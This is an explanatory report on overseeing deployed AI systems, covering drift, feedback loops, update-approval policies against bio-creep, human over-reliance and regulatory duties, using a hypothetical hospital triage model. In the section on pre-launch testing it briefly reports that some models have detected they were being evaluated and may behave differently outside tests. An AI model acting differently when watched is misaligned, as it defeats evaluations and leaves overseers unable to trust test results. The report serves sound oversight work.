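# Overseeing AI systems after deployment: reassessment, change control and retirement

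## What it means to oversee an AI system after launch

Post-deployment oversight means measuring how an AI system performs once an organisation is using it, deciding whether it may stay in use, controlling changes to it and eventually taking it out of service. It follows the pre-launch assessment, in which someone tests the system and approves it for a particular use. Such assessments are now common, but what should follow them is less settled. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops on the question in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report wide agreement that organisations need to monitor deployed systems, but few tested methods and no common vocabulary.

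### A hospital that sorts referral letters

A hypothetical hospital uses a model to sort referral letters from family doctors into urgent and routine. At launch, the model handles 200 letters a week and a doctor reads every one. Two years later, it handles 4,000 a week and doctors read mainly the letters marked urgent. Even if the model is as accurate as it was at launch, the hospital is now running a different system from the one it approved.

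Most clinics triage referral letters by hand. In rheumatology, a consultant or senior registrar usually reads them, according to *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, a comparison of 23 language models. Some letters describe giant cell arteritis, which can blind a patient, and others describe joint conditions that can safely wait months. Patients with early inflammatory arthritis have worse long-term outcomes when they are assessed late, so the most serious mistake is marking an urgent letter as routine.

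Evidence on automated sorting is limited. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, found ten studies that compared a model with human sorting of outpatient referrals. Eight had reached only the prototype stage. One system was in live use at a hospital in Chile, where staff used it voluntarily to correct human misclassifications. The search ended in February 2024, so it missed later language models. Foley, Hession and colleagues (2026), in *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, have since set out a plan for a review that will also cover acute care and safety.

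### What an assessment before launch establishes

An assessment produces a claim only about how well the system performed on specific data, for a specific purpose, with specific people checking its output. The purpose, users, cases and conditions that the assessors considered make up the system's approved scope.

One of the ten studies in the review shows how narrow the data can be. In 2021, Tan tested a model on 52 Australian letters to eye specialists that had been held back from training. The model got the urgency right in 81 per cent of them, or about 42 letters. Because the sample is so small, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true accuracy runs from about 68 to 89 per cent. That range reflects only chance variation among similar letters, so the model's accuracy could fall outside it in another specialty, another country or a later year.

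The people who check a system's output affect its results as much as the data does. Suppose a hospital tested a model for sorting letters while a doctor read every letter and corrected the sorting. A good result would reflect the combined performance of the model and the doctor. If the doctor later stopped reading the letters marked routine, the hospital would be relying on the model alone for those letters, and it may never have measured how well the model performs without the doctor.

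In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, *Article 3* defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. That purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use" stated by the supplier. An accuracy figure without any context therefore does not describe performance as the Act defines it.

Pre-launch testing has limits that matter from the first day of use. Rao and colleagues point out that real use lacks the controls of a test environment. Many AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently outside tests. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) add in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a benchmark usually examines one model, while an organisation runs a chain of data feeds, software and human decisions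 around it.

The verdict also depends on the criterion chosen. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool produced disproportionately many false alarms for Black defendants. Its developer replied that the scores met a different test of fairness called calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in each group. More measurement would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides were using different criteria for fairness.

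### What changes afterwards

The system itself can change when its supplier retrains it, replaces the underlying model, rewrites its instructions or connects it to new tools. Retraining on new cases can damage performance on old ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. If the hospital's supplier retrained the model on heart clinic letters, the model might become worse at sorting letters about joints. A buyer may not learn of an update, and participants in the NIST workshops complained of the effort it takes to keep up with vendors' releases.

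A system's surroundings can change even when the system does not. Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives, or in how those data relate to the right answer. At the hospital, a new letter template might move the description of symptoms to a place where the model handles it poorly, which is a change in the data. A new clinical guideline might instead make a previously routine symptom urgent, which changes the right answer for some letters even though the letters look the same as before. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists record templates and a shifting mix of cases among the things to watch after release. It also warns that re-running a fixed set of old cases cannot show whether an evaluation tool is still reliable on current ones. Clinicians have to review new cases to find that out.

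A system's exposure, meaning the number and importance of the decisions it affects in a given period, can grow. The hospital's has risen twentyfold by volume alone, so an unchanged error rate yields far more errors. Some regulators already treat growth itself as a risk factor. From May 2027, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and insurers, will expect those institutions to rate the risk of each model they use. Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025), the factors in that rating include the size and growth of the portfolio a model covers, as well as the model's complexity and autonomy.

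The purpose can also change, often without anyone seeing it as a new use. Hospital managers might notice that the share of letters marked urgent predicts next month's workload, and start using it to plan staffing. Or another department might start using the model for its own letters. The approved scope covers neither use, even though the software is the same.

A fifth change is that people and the organisation come to rely more on the system. Reliance is how far decisions depend on a system's output. It shows in how rarely people check or override that output, and in how hard it would be to do the work without the system. If a doctor needs two minutes to read each letter, reading 200 letters a week takes less than seven hours. Reading 4,000 takes about 133 hours, the full working time of more than three doctors. If the hospital doesn't hire more people to read the letters, its reliance on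 the model grows even if nobody decides that the model deserves more trust. After two years, the staff who once sorted letters have other duties, and newer colleagues may never have learned to do it.

Reliance is not a fault in itself, since an accurate system that people ignore helps nobody. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe appropriate reliance as stepping in when the output is wrong and trusting it when the system works well. The difficulty is telling the two situations apart from outside. If doctors overrule the model once in a thousand letters, the model may be excellent, or the doctors may have stopped looking. (Overrides at the other extreme are informative too: OSFI names excessive overrides as a possible reason to retire a model.)

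Reliance on an AI system can also cut off the information that would reveal a problem. Doctors who read only the letters marked urgent will find the false alarms among them but miss the urgent letters marked routine, at least until a patient comes to harm or a family doctor calls. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* addresses a similar blind spot in automated judges, AI models that check another system's output, and recommends that reviewers sample what the judge rejects as well as what it accepts.

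### Monitoring, reassessment, change management and decommissioning

People often use these words loosely. They name different activities, and each ends in a different decision.

| Activity | What people do | Decision it ends in | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Regularly measure performance, use and effects | Carry on, or call for action | A doctor re-reads a random sample of routine letters each month |
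| Reassessment | Judge afresh whether the system is fit for its present use | Continue, continue within limits, suspend or retire | A committee decides whether 4,000 letters a week with partial reading is acceptable |
| Change management | Propose, test, approve and record a change, and keep a way to reverse it | Release this change or reject it | Staff try the supplier's new version on past and recent letters before switching |
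| Decommissioning | Plan the end of the system, its data, its records and the work that depended on it | When to stop, and what takes over | Doctors return to reading letters, or a replacement starts |

Measurements are of little use unless someone has to act on them. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care monitors its AI systems. It checks whether each system runs without faults, stays accurate as medical practice changes, and still benefits clinicians and patients. Each monitoring plan names the measures, the dates for reviewing them, the person who must act when they change, and the action to take. A trigger is an event, date or measured value, set in advance, at which someone must reassess the system.

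Reassessment reconsiders the original decision to approve a system. OSFI expects approval decisions throughout a model's life, including whether to keep using it. How often to reassess is unsettled, and Rao and colleagues include when an organisation may stop reassessing among the open questions they collected.

Change management is the most familiar of the four to software engineers, but it covers only changes that somebody proposes to the system. The volume of letters can rise, medical practice can change and doctors can start to read less without anyone proposing it. An organisation that manages proposed changes well may think it has the whole problem covered, but it will find these other changes only if it is measuring them or a reassessment falls due.

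Decommissioning a system takes more than switching it off, because other software and other people may depend on its output. The hospital can stop using the system safely only if it has a fallback, a tested way of doing the work when the system is unavailable or withdrawn. The fallback deteriorates as people rely on the system, so the hospital needs to consider retirement well before it wants to retire the system.

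A doctor reading letters one at a time provides only part of this oversight. Gaube and colleagues separate three layers of human oversight. In real time, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. At the systemic level, a developer watches results across many patients and retrains the model if the results drift. At the compliance level, an officer checks that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties and can order a correction. At launch, the invented hospital has ample real-time oversight but may have nobody at the systemic level, where a slow decline would be visible.

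### Who is responsible for what

The EU's AI Act divides the work between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In the example, the company that sells the model is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The duties below apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

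The deployer's duties concern daily use. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs that are under its control, normally for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

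The provider has to monitor the system across all its customers. The European Commission's text of *Article 72* obliges it to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, under a written plan. Deployers may supply some of those data, and without them the provider would know little about local practice. Explaining a rise in missed cases, for example, could require both the provider's knowledge that it updated the model in March and the hospital's knowledge that its doctors stopped reading routine letters in the spring.

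Article 26 doesn't limit how many outputs a system may produce or set a minimum share that people must read, so growth from 200 letters to 4,000 breaks no explicit limit unless the provider wrote one into its instructions. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to it (a term with its own legal test) or changes a system's intended purpose in certain ways. None of this binds hospitals or their suppliers yet. The high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by existing sectoral laws, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

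Responsibilities can be divided more finely within one organisation. OSFI distinguishes a model's owner, developer, reviewer, approver and user, and wants review to be independent of development. A hospital with one data specialist will struggle to fill five roles, but it still needs someone other than the person whose project it is to judge the model.

### The kinds of evidence

Claims about what happens after launch rest on several kinds of evidence. Theory can show that risk must rise under stated assumptions, such as growing volume and less checking, but it cannot show how often those assumptions hold. Experiments can isolate a cause. For example, researchers can give two groups of doctors the same letters, with more accurate advice for one group than the other, and count the mistakes each group misses. But the sessions are usually short, and the participants know they are in a study.

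Field measurements show how real systems perform over months or years, which is what a hospital most needs to know. But they require knowing the right answers, which often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. When performance falls, several possible causes may have changed at once. Case reports show that a failure happened and sometimes how, but not how often failures happen, because those that reach the press are a poor sample of failures in general. Regulations and companies' published policies show what organisations must do or have promised to do. Inspections, audits and records of actual decisions are needed to establish whether they do it.

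## Why risk can grow after a system has been approved

A test before launch measures how often a system is wrong. The harm the system does in use also depends on how many cases it handles and how many of its mistakes nobody catches:

uncaught errors = cases × error rate × share of errors not caught

All three quantities can change after approval. Theory can show how each change affects the total and why the people in charge may be slow to notice.

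### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose the hospital's model gets 4 per cent of referral letters wrong at launch, when doctors read every letter and catch nine in ten mistakes. Two years later, an improved version gets only 2 per cent wrong, but doctors now read mainly the letters marked urgent and catch half the mistakes.

| | At launch | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Letters a week | 200 | 4,000 |
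| Error rate | 4% | 2% |
| Errors a week | 8 | 80 |
| Share not caught | 10% | 50% |
| Uncaught errors a week | 0.8 | 40 |

Fifty times as many mistakes now get past the doctors, even though the model's error rate has halved. The system handles 20 times as many cases, and doctors miss five times as large a share of the mistakes. To get back to 0.8 missed mistakes a week at the new volume, doctors would have to catch 99 per cent of the model's mistakes, or its error rate would have to fall to 0.04 per cent.

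A higher total of uncaught mistakes is not in itself a reason to stop using the model. A hospital that handles more letters also helps more patients, and doctors sorting 4,000 letters by hand would make more mistakes than doctors sorting 200. To compare the model with sorting by hand, the hospital needs the rate of uncaught mistakes per letter. That rate has risen from 0.4 to 1 per cent, so the risk to an individual patient is two and a half times what it was. The total matters more for deciding how much to spend on checking. A safeguard that costs a doctor's salary is hard to justify for 42 uncaught mistakes a year, but much easier for 2,080.

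The formula counts all mistakes alike, which can hide the worst ones. Suppose 40 of the 80 weekly mistakes are false alarms and the other 40 are urgent letters marked routine. If doctors read only the letters marked urgent, the share not caught could still be 50 per cent, but every missed mistake would be the dangerous kind. The hospital therefore needs to do the calculation separately for each kind of mistake.

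### Three kinds of drift

The error rate can rise while the software stays the same. Write x for a letter, y for the right answer (urgent or routine) and p(x, y) for how often each combination arrives. Drift is then a change in p(x, y), and there are two ways to break this quantity into parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the chance that y is the right answer for a letter x, and p(x | y) describes what letters with right answer y look like. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses these parts to define three types of drift.

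In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but p(y | x) does not. Suppose the model gets 1 per cent of letters about joints wrong and 6 per cent of letters about hearts. If 80 per cent of letters concern joints and the rest concern hearts, the overall error rate is 2 per cent. If the share about joints falls to 60 per cent, the overall error rate rises to 3 per cent, although the error rate for each kind of letter is unchanged.

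In a label shift, the frequency of each outcome, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs for a given outcome, p(x | y), does not. Dolin and colleagues give the example of seasonal flu, which becomes more common in winter while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose a model misses 10 per cent of urgent letters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of routine ones. If one letter in ten is urgent, it misclassifies 1.9 per cent of all letters. If one in five is urgent, it misclassifies 2.8 per cent, and the number of missed urgent letters doubles.

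In concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct outputs, p(y | x), changes while the inputs stay the same. For example, a new guideline might make a routine symptom urgent. If the symptom appears in one letter in a hundred, a model that correctly marked those letters as routine now gets an extra 1 per cent of letters wrong. Software that monitors only the letters can't detect the problem, because the letters haven't changed.

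Many researchers use a simpler division, calling a change in p(x) virtual drift and a change in p(y | x) real drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) says that virtual drift can be detected without knowing the right answers, but real drift typically can't. Either kind can happen abruptly, as when a guideline takes effect on a set date. It can also happen gradually, with old and new patterns coexisting for a while, or in small continuous steps.

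Real changes rarely fit one type. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that in an epidemic the frequency of a disease may change while mutations or partly effective vaccines also change its symptoms. They also argue that the type of drift should not determine when to raise an alarm. If the share of letters about joints rose to 90 per cent in the example above, the error rate would fall to 1.5 per cent, and a warning would waste time. Their method raises an alarm only when the error rate, or another measure of loss, exceeds its original level by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

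The type still matters for deciding what to do next. After a change of guideline, the supplier has to retrain the model on the new answers. After a pure covariate shift, retraining may achieve little. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, offers a way to tell the two apart by comparing an older batch of cases with a recent one. Let z record which batch a case came from. The information that a case gives about z has two parts:

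I(z; x, y) = I(z; x) + I(z; y | x)

The first part measures how far the inputs have moved. The second part is zero whenever the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged, even if the inputs have moved far. If the two batches barely overlap, the data can't show whether the relation has changed, and Oda's monitor reports the batches as incomparable.

Oda tested this on simulated streams of 20,000 cases, with a change halfway through. A detector that monitored only the inputs missed every change in the relation, while Oda's monitor detected them all. It also raised no false alarms in 40 runs, though with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9 per cent. Retraining after a pure covariate shift used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, because the model already suited the new inputs. A model that does badly on heart letters could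 gain much more from training on more of them.

### When predictions change the data

Drift can also come from the system itself. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there and fills it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, review the theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that arise once people use it. The model's average loss in use, called its performative risk, is

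PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A test on past data measures Risk(θ, D(φ)), the risk of model θ on data that arose while model φ was in use. Once θ is deployed, its risk is Risk(θ, D(θ)). The difference between the two is due to the effect of switching models on the data, which cannot be measured from past data alone.

This gap can make a useful system look bad. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would deteriorate without treatment. Clinicians treat all 100 and prevent 40 of those 60 cases. The records then count the 40 prevented cases as false alarms, so they show 20 correct warnings instead of 60, and 80 false alarms instead of 40. If the hospital withdrew the model for raising too many false alarms, it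 would lose the early treatment that prevented those 40 cases.

The size of this distortion depends on how people respond to the model's predictions. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. When clinicians trust the model, patients with high predicted risk tend to get more follow-up care. If that care works, fewer of them return. The model can therefore seem to become less accurate as clinicians rely on it more, even if neither the model nor the patients have changed.

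Feedback can also make a harmful system look good. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that helps decide who receives ECMO, a machine that does the work of failing lungs. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with a predicted chance above 10 per cent, so the patient dies without it. After the developers retrain the model on such cases, it predicts a survival chance of zero for similar patients. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital can't learn this from its own data because none of them receive it.

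Repeated retraining can settle on a model that no other model would outperform on the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable, and they set out a theorem on when retraining reaches one. Let ε measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, and let γ and β describe the curvature and smoothness of the loss function. If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With a factor of one half, five rounds leave at most about 3 per cent of the original distance. If ε is larger, the theorem no longer guarantees that retraining settles. A stable model also need not be a good one, because another model might produce better data and a lower loss.

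van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a common measure of accuracy can improve while patients do worse. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who survived above a random patient who did not. In their example, a hospital used to give radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. It now uses a model to reserve treatment for patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the people it would have helped.

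Suppose, as an invented example, that the two groups are equally large and 70 per cent of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive with treatment and 20 per cent without it. The change raises the model's AUC from 0.65 to 0.75 because its predictions of poor survival for patients with fast-growing tumours have become more accurate. At a hospital that had previously treated nobody, the same rise would be good news, because it would come from more patients with slow-growing tumours surviving.

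The proof covers a simple setting in which patients fall into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. It still shows that stable or rising accuracy does not establish that a system is safe. A hospital also needs to know how treatment changed and what happened to patients as a result. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning some units to use a model and others not to, although such trials are expensive and can take years.

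The referral hospital is partly protected because a doctor can often judge a letter's urgency from its text. If the hospital instead judged the model by whether patients later came to harm, many correct urgent labels would look unnecessary because prompt appointments had prevented the harm.

### How long a rise in errors goes unnoticed

Suppose the model's error rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent. The hospital can discover this by having doctors check a random sample of letters, but a small sample will often contain too few errors to distinguish the two rates. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of the agency's online statistics handbook, derives the number of checks from a normal approximation. For a test that looks only for a rise, the number is

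n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The constant 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real rise. With rates of 2 and 3 per cent, n is about 1,400. Smaller changes need far more checks: about 5,200 for a rise to 2.5 per cent, against 390 for a rise to 4 per cent.

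If doctors audit 10 per cent of letters, the wait depends on volume.

| | 200 letters a week | 4,000 letters a week |
|---|---|---|
| Letters audited a week | 20 | 400 |
| Time to check 1,400 | 70 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| Auditing time a week, at two minutes a letter | 40 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Extra errors during the wait | 140 | 140 |

Higher volume speeds up detection, so growth in exposure has some safety benefit. But it does not reduce the number of extra errors the model makes before the hospital notices. At either volume, 14,000 letters pass through the system while doctors audit 1,400, and an extra 1 per cent of the 14,000 contain errors. If doctors outside the audit catch fewer of those errors at the higher volume, more will reach patients.

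The benefit also disappears if the hospital does not audit more letters as volume grows. If it still checked 20 letters a week at the higher volume, it would wait 70 weeks, during which the model would make 2,800 extra errors. This mistake is easy to make because auditing 10 per cent of letters at that volume takes more than 13 hours of a doctor's time each week.

The figure of 1,400 is optimistic. It assumes the hospital knows the old error rate exactly. If the hospital had to estimate that rate from a sample too, it would need about 3,000 checked letters from each period. The calculation also treats all letters as one group. If only one clinic's letters are getting worse, and that clinic sends a tenth of the total, reaching 1,400 checks on its letters takes ten times as long. The right answers may also arrive late. In Oda's simulations, delaying the answers by 1,000 cases delayed the detection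 of real drift by as many.

Checking more often raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs a separate test on each month's letters, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time, has a 46 per cent chance of at least one in a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this by using confidence bounds that hold simultaneously at every point during monitoring. Their method computes a lower bound on the current error rate and an upper bound on the original one. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm then stays below a chosen limit, however long monitoring lasts.

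With that protection, clear evidence takes longer to arrive because the bounds are wider. When conditions change over time, Podkopaev and Ramdas's basic test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so two good years can hide a bad month. They suggest starting a new test at each point in time and raising the alarm when any test detects a rise. This detects recent changes sooner but gives up the guarantee against ever raising a false alarm. The hospital would instead have to choose an acceptable average time between false alarms.

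### Bio-creep

A supplier can respond to drift by updating the model, but a series of updates can gradually make the model worse even if each one passes a test. This is called bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials, in which researchers often try to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, small losses can add up.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) applied the idea to medical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just proposed letting companies release updates under rules agreed in advance, an early form of what became predetermined change control plans. Feng and colleagues asked which rules would keep quality from declining. They judged each model by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies)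 and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). They considered an update acceptable if it improved at least one and worsened neither by more than a set margin, 5 percentage points in their simulations.

Quality can decline under this rule even if every test gives the right answer. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the model before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. Repeating the pair eight times would lower both by 10 points.

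Repeated submissions also make it more likely that an unacceptable update will pass by chance. A test at the 5 per cent level wrongly passes an unacceptable update up to one time in twenty. If a company submits ten unacceptable updates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Updates much worse than the current model will pass less often. But software updates are quick and cheap to propose, so a company can make many more submissions than a drug maker could.

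Comparing every update with the original model limits how far quality can fall below the starting point, but it doesn't protect improvements made since. If a model improves from 70 to 80 per cent sensitivity, a later version with 72 per cent would still beat the original, even though it would miss more ill patients than the version it replaced.

Feng and colleagues therefore designed two stricter policies. In both, an update must be acceptable compared with every model approved so far. The tests start with the oldest model and stop at the first failure. This lets the company run each test at the same significance level without increasing the overall chance of a wrong approval.

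The first strict policy, BAC, limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved model. Each proposed update uses up some of the permitted chance of error, which becomes available again once the update's tests leave the window. The simulations allowed 0.2 expected bad approvals over 15 time steps. If 15 updates shared this allowance equally, the policy would test each at about the 1.3 per cent level instead of 5 per cent. An endless window would give the strongest protection, but the company would eventually use up its allowance and could hardly get any update approved.

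The second, BABR, lets a company earn a larger budget by proving real improvement. An approved model that is shown to be better than the previous benchmark becomes the new benchmark. The policy then limits the ratio

expected bad approvals ÷ expected (1 + number of new benchmarks)

It applies a similar limit to benchmarks approved by mistake. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could easily inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two similar models.

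They compared these policies with four simpler ones, running each simulation 50 times. In one simulation, the developer kept proposing slightly worse models through trade-offs like the one above. In another, the models first improved, then alternated between getting worse and better. The table gives the highest average number of bad approvals in any window and the sensitivity of the last approved model.

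| Policy | Rule for updates | Bad approvals, worsening models | Final sensitivity | Bad approvals, alternating models | Final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Approve none | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% |
| Blind | Approve all | Not reported | Not reported | 15 | 71.1% |
| Baseline | Test against the original | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.3 | 74.9% |
| Reset | Test against the latest approved model | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% |
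| BAC | Test against all approved models, within a budget | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% |
| BABR | As BAC, with a budget that improvement can increase | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% |

Neither simple test worked in both simulations. Testing against the latest model let sensitivity drop by about 7 points when the proposed models kept getting worse. Testing against the original prevented most of that drop, but it let through many bad updates when quality went up and down. The two strict policies did well in both simulations. Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

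Strict approval policies also delay good updates. In a third simulation, the developer retrained a model on a growing body of data, so most updates were improvements. The final models were almost equally good under BAC and under blind approval. But average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5 per cent under BAC and 92.2 per cent under blind approval, because BAC took longer to approve the better versions. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies limit bio-creep without greatly slowing beneficial updates. That holds for the final models, but patients treated in the meantime would have received noticeably less accurate results.

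The guarantees also depend on a stable population. In another simulation, the data changed so that a model could look better at one time and worse at another. The model that BAC had approved by the end had a sensitivity of 63.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the original model. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably constant before using either policy. They also acknowledge that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of good updates. For regulators who want both error control and that benefit, they suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

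### Approving updates while the data change

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, took up the harder case of changing data. No single approval rule works everywhere. Quick approval is best when data are stable and updates are good, while caution is best when data change often. Feng's method, called learning to approve, runs several rules side by side and gives more weight to those that have recently done well:

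new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × recent loss)

The constant λ sets how quickly the weights respond. One of the rules is to abstain from making a prediction and pass the case to a human expert or order another test. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss, δ. Feng proves that with suitable settings, the expected average loss stays below δ plus a chosen margin, even if updates are bad and the data shift in response to earlier approvals. The proof requires that the data change by no more than a known amount from one period to the next.

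In four simulations, a version that chose among 12 rules did as well as or better than the best of four fixed rules. It abstained more often when the data kept shifting in ways that spoiled new models, and less often when the data were stable. Feng then tried the method on predicting deaths in ten years of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The average loss of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Learning to approve kept the average at about 0.08, although approving every update would have done slightly better, at 0.075. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, an unchanged model's error in predicting star ratings rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars, so leaving a model alone can carry a risk too. Repeatedly testing updates worked best on the Yelp data, and learning to approve came close.

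These tests were easier than real use in some respects. The hospital that supplied the records had randomly shifted their dates within a year to protect patients' privacy, which blurs sudden changes. Feng also assumes that correct answers are available for a representative sample in every period, and tracks only one measure of performance. A hospital would need to track several measures and check how the model performs for different groups of patients.

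The value of the guarantee also depends on the option to abstain. In the simulations, average losses could exceed the cost of abstaining by a margin of 60 per cent of δ without breaking the guarantee. The cost of passing a case to a human is also unlikely to stay fixed. If a sudden change in the letters made the referral hospital's model abstain on most of them, the hospital might not have enough doctors to read them, and patients would wait. The method works only if the hospital keeps a fallback that can handle a surge in abstentions.

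### What models and simulations cannot show

These results depend on quantities that someone has to measure in practice. The retraining theorem requires that data respond only weakly to a change of model, but it does not establish how strongly doctors and patients respond in a real hospital. Feng's guarantee depends on a limit on how fast data change, which a hospital would have to estimate from past data that may not resemble future data. Running a simulation 50 times reduces the effect of chance but does not make the simulated conditions more realistic. Feng and colleagues chose how quickly their proposed models got worse, and a careful supplier might never propose such a series of models.

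Most of the models also cover only one problem at a time. At the hospital, rising volume could lead doctors to check fewer letters, leaving fewer known answers for detecting drift. The supplier might then retrain the model on its own unchecked decisions. The separate results suggest that these problems could reinforce one another, but they give no estimate of the combined effect. Much of the theory concerns systems that give a single prediction. Dolin and colleagues exclude language models from their framework because these models can give different answers to the same request and raise further problems, such as changes in the prompts people use.

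The simple exposure calculation gives 40 uncaught errors a week because it assumes that doctors catch only half of the mistakes. If they still caught 90 per cent, 8 would get through. At 99 per cent, the total would be 0.8, the same as at launch. Only evidence about how people check a system's output can show which figure is realistic.

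## Whether people check less as they come to rely on AI

The harm an AI system does depends partly on the share of its errors that people catch, and that share may fall as they get used to the system. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a job leaves its operator to watch for rare faults and to take over in an emergency with skills they no longer practise, and that people do both badly.

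In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, in which people tend to lean on an automated system, from automation bias, in which they tend to adopt its advice without checking it independently. They attributed both to how people divide their limited attention. On that account, checking a system less often when it is nearly always right can be a sensible use of attention, so a fall in checking does not prove that people have become careless.

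*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that result from automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow a system's wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem the system did not flag. People can also rely on a system too little, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

### Doctors given faulty advice

Researchers can test for automation bias by planting errors in an AI's output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate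 errors in three of the six cases.

Doctors given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3 per cent for those given faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected scores only on the three altered cases, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

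A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, again with errors in three. To test a remedy, it also showed one group the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three different language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such a warning can help only when the other models don't make the same mistake as the one giving the advice.

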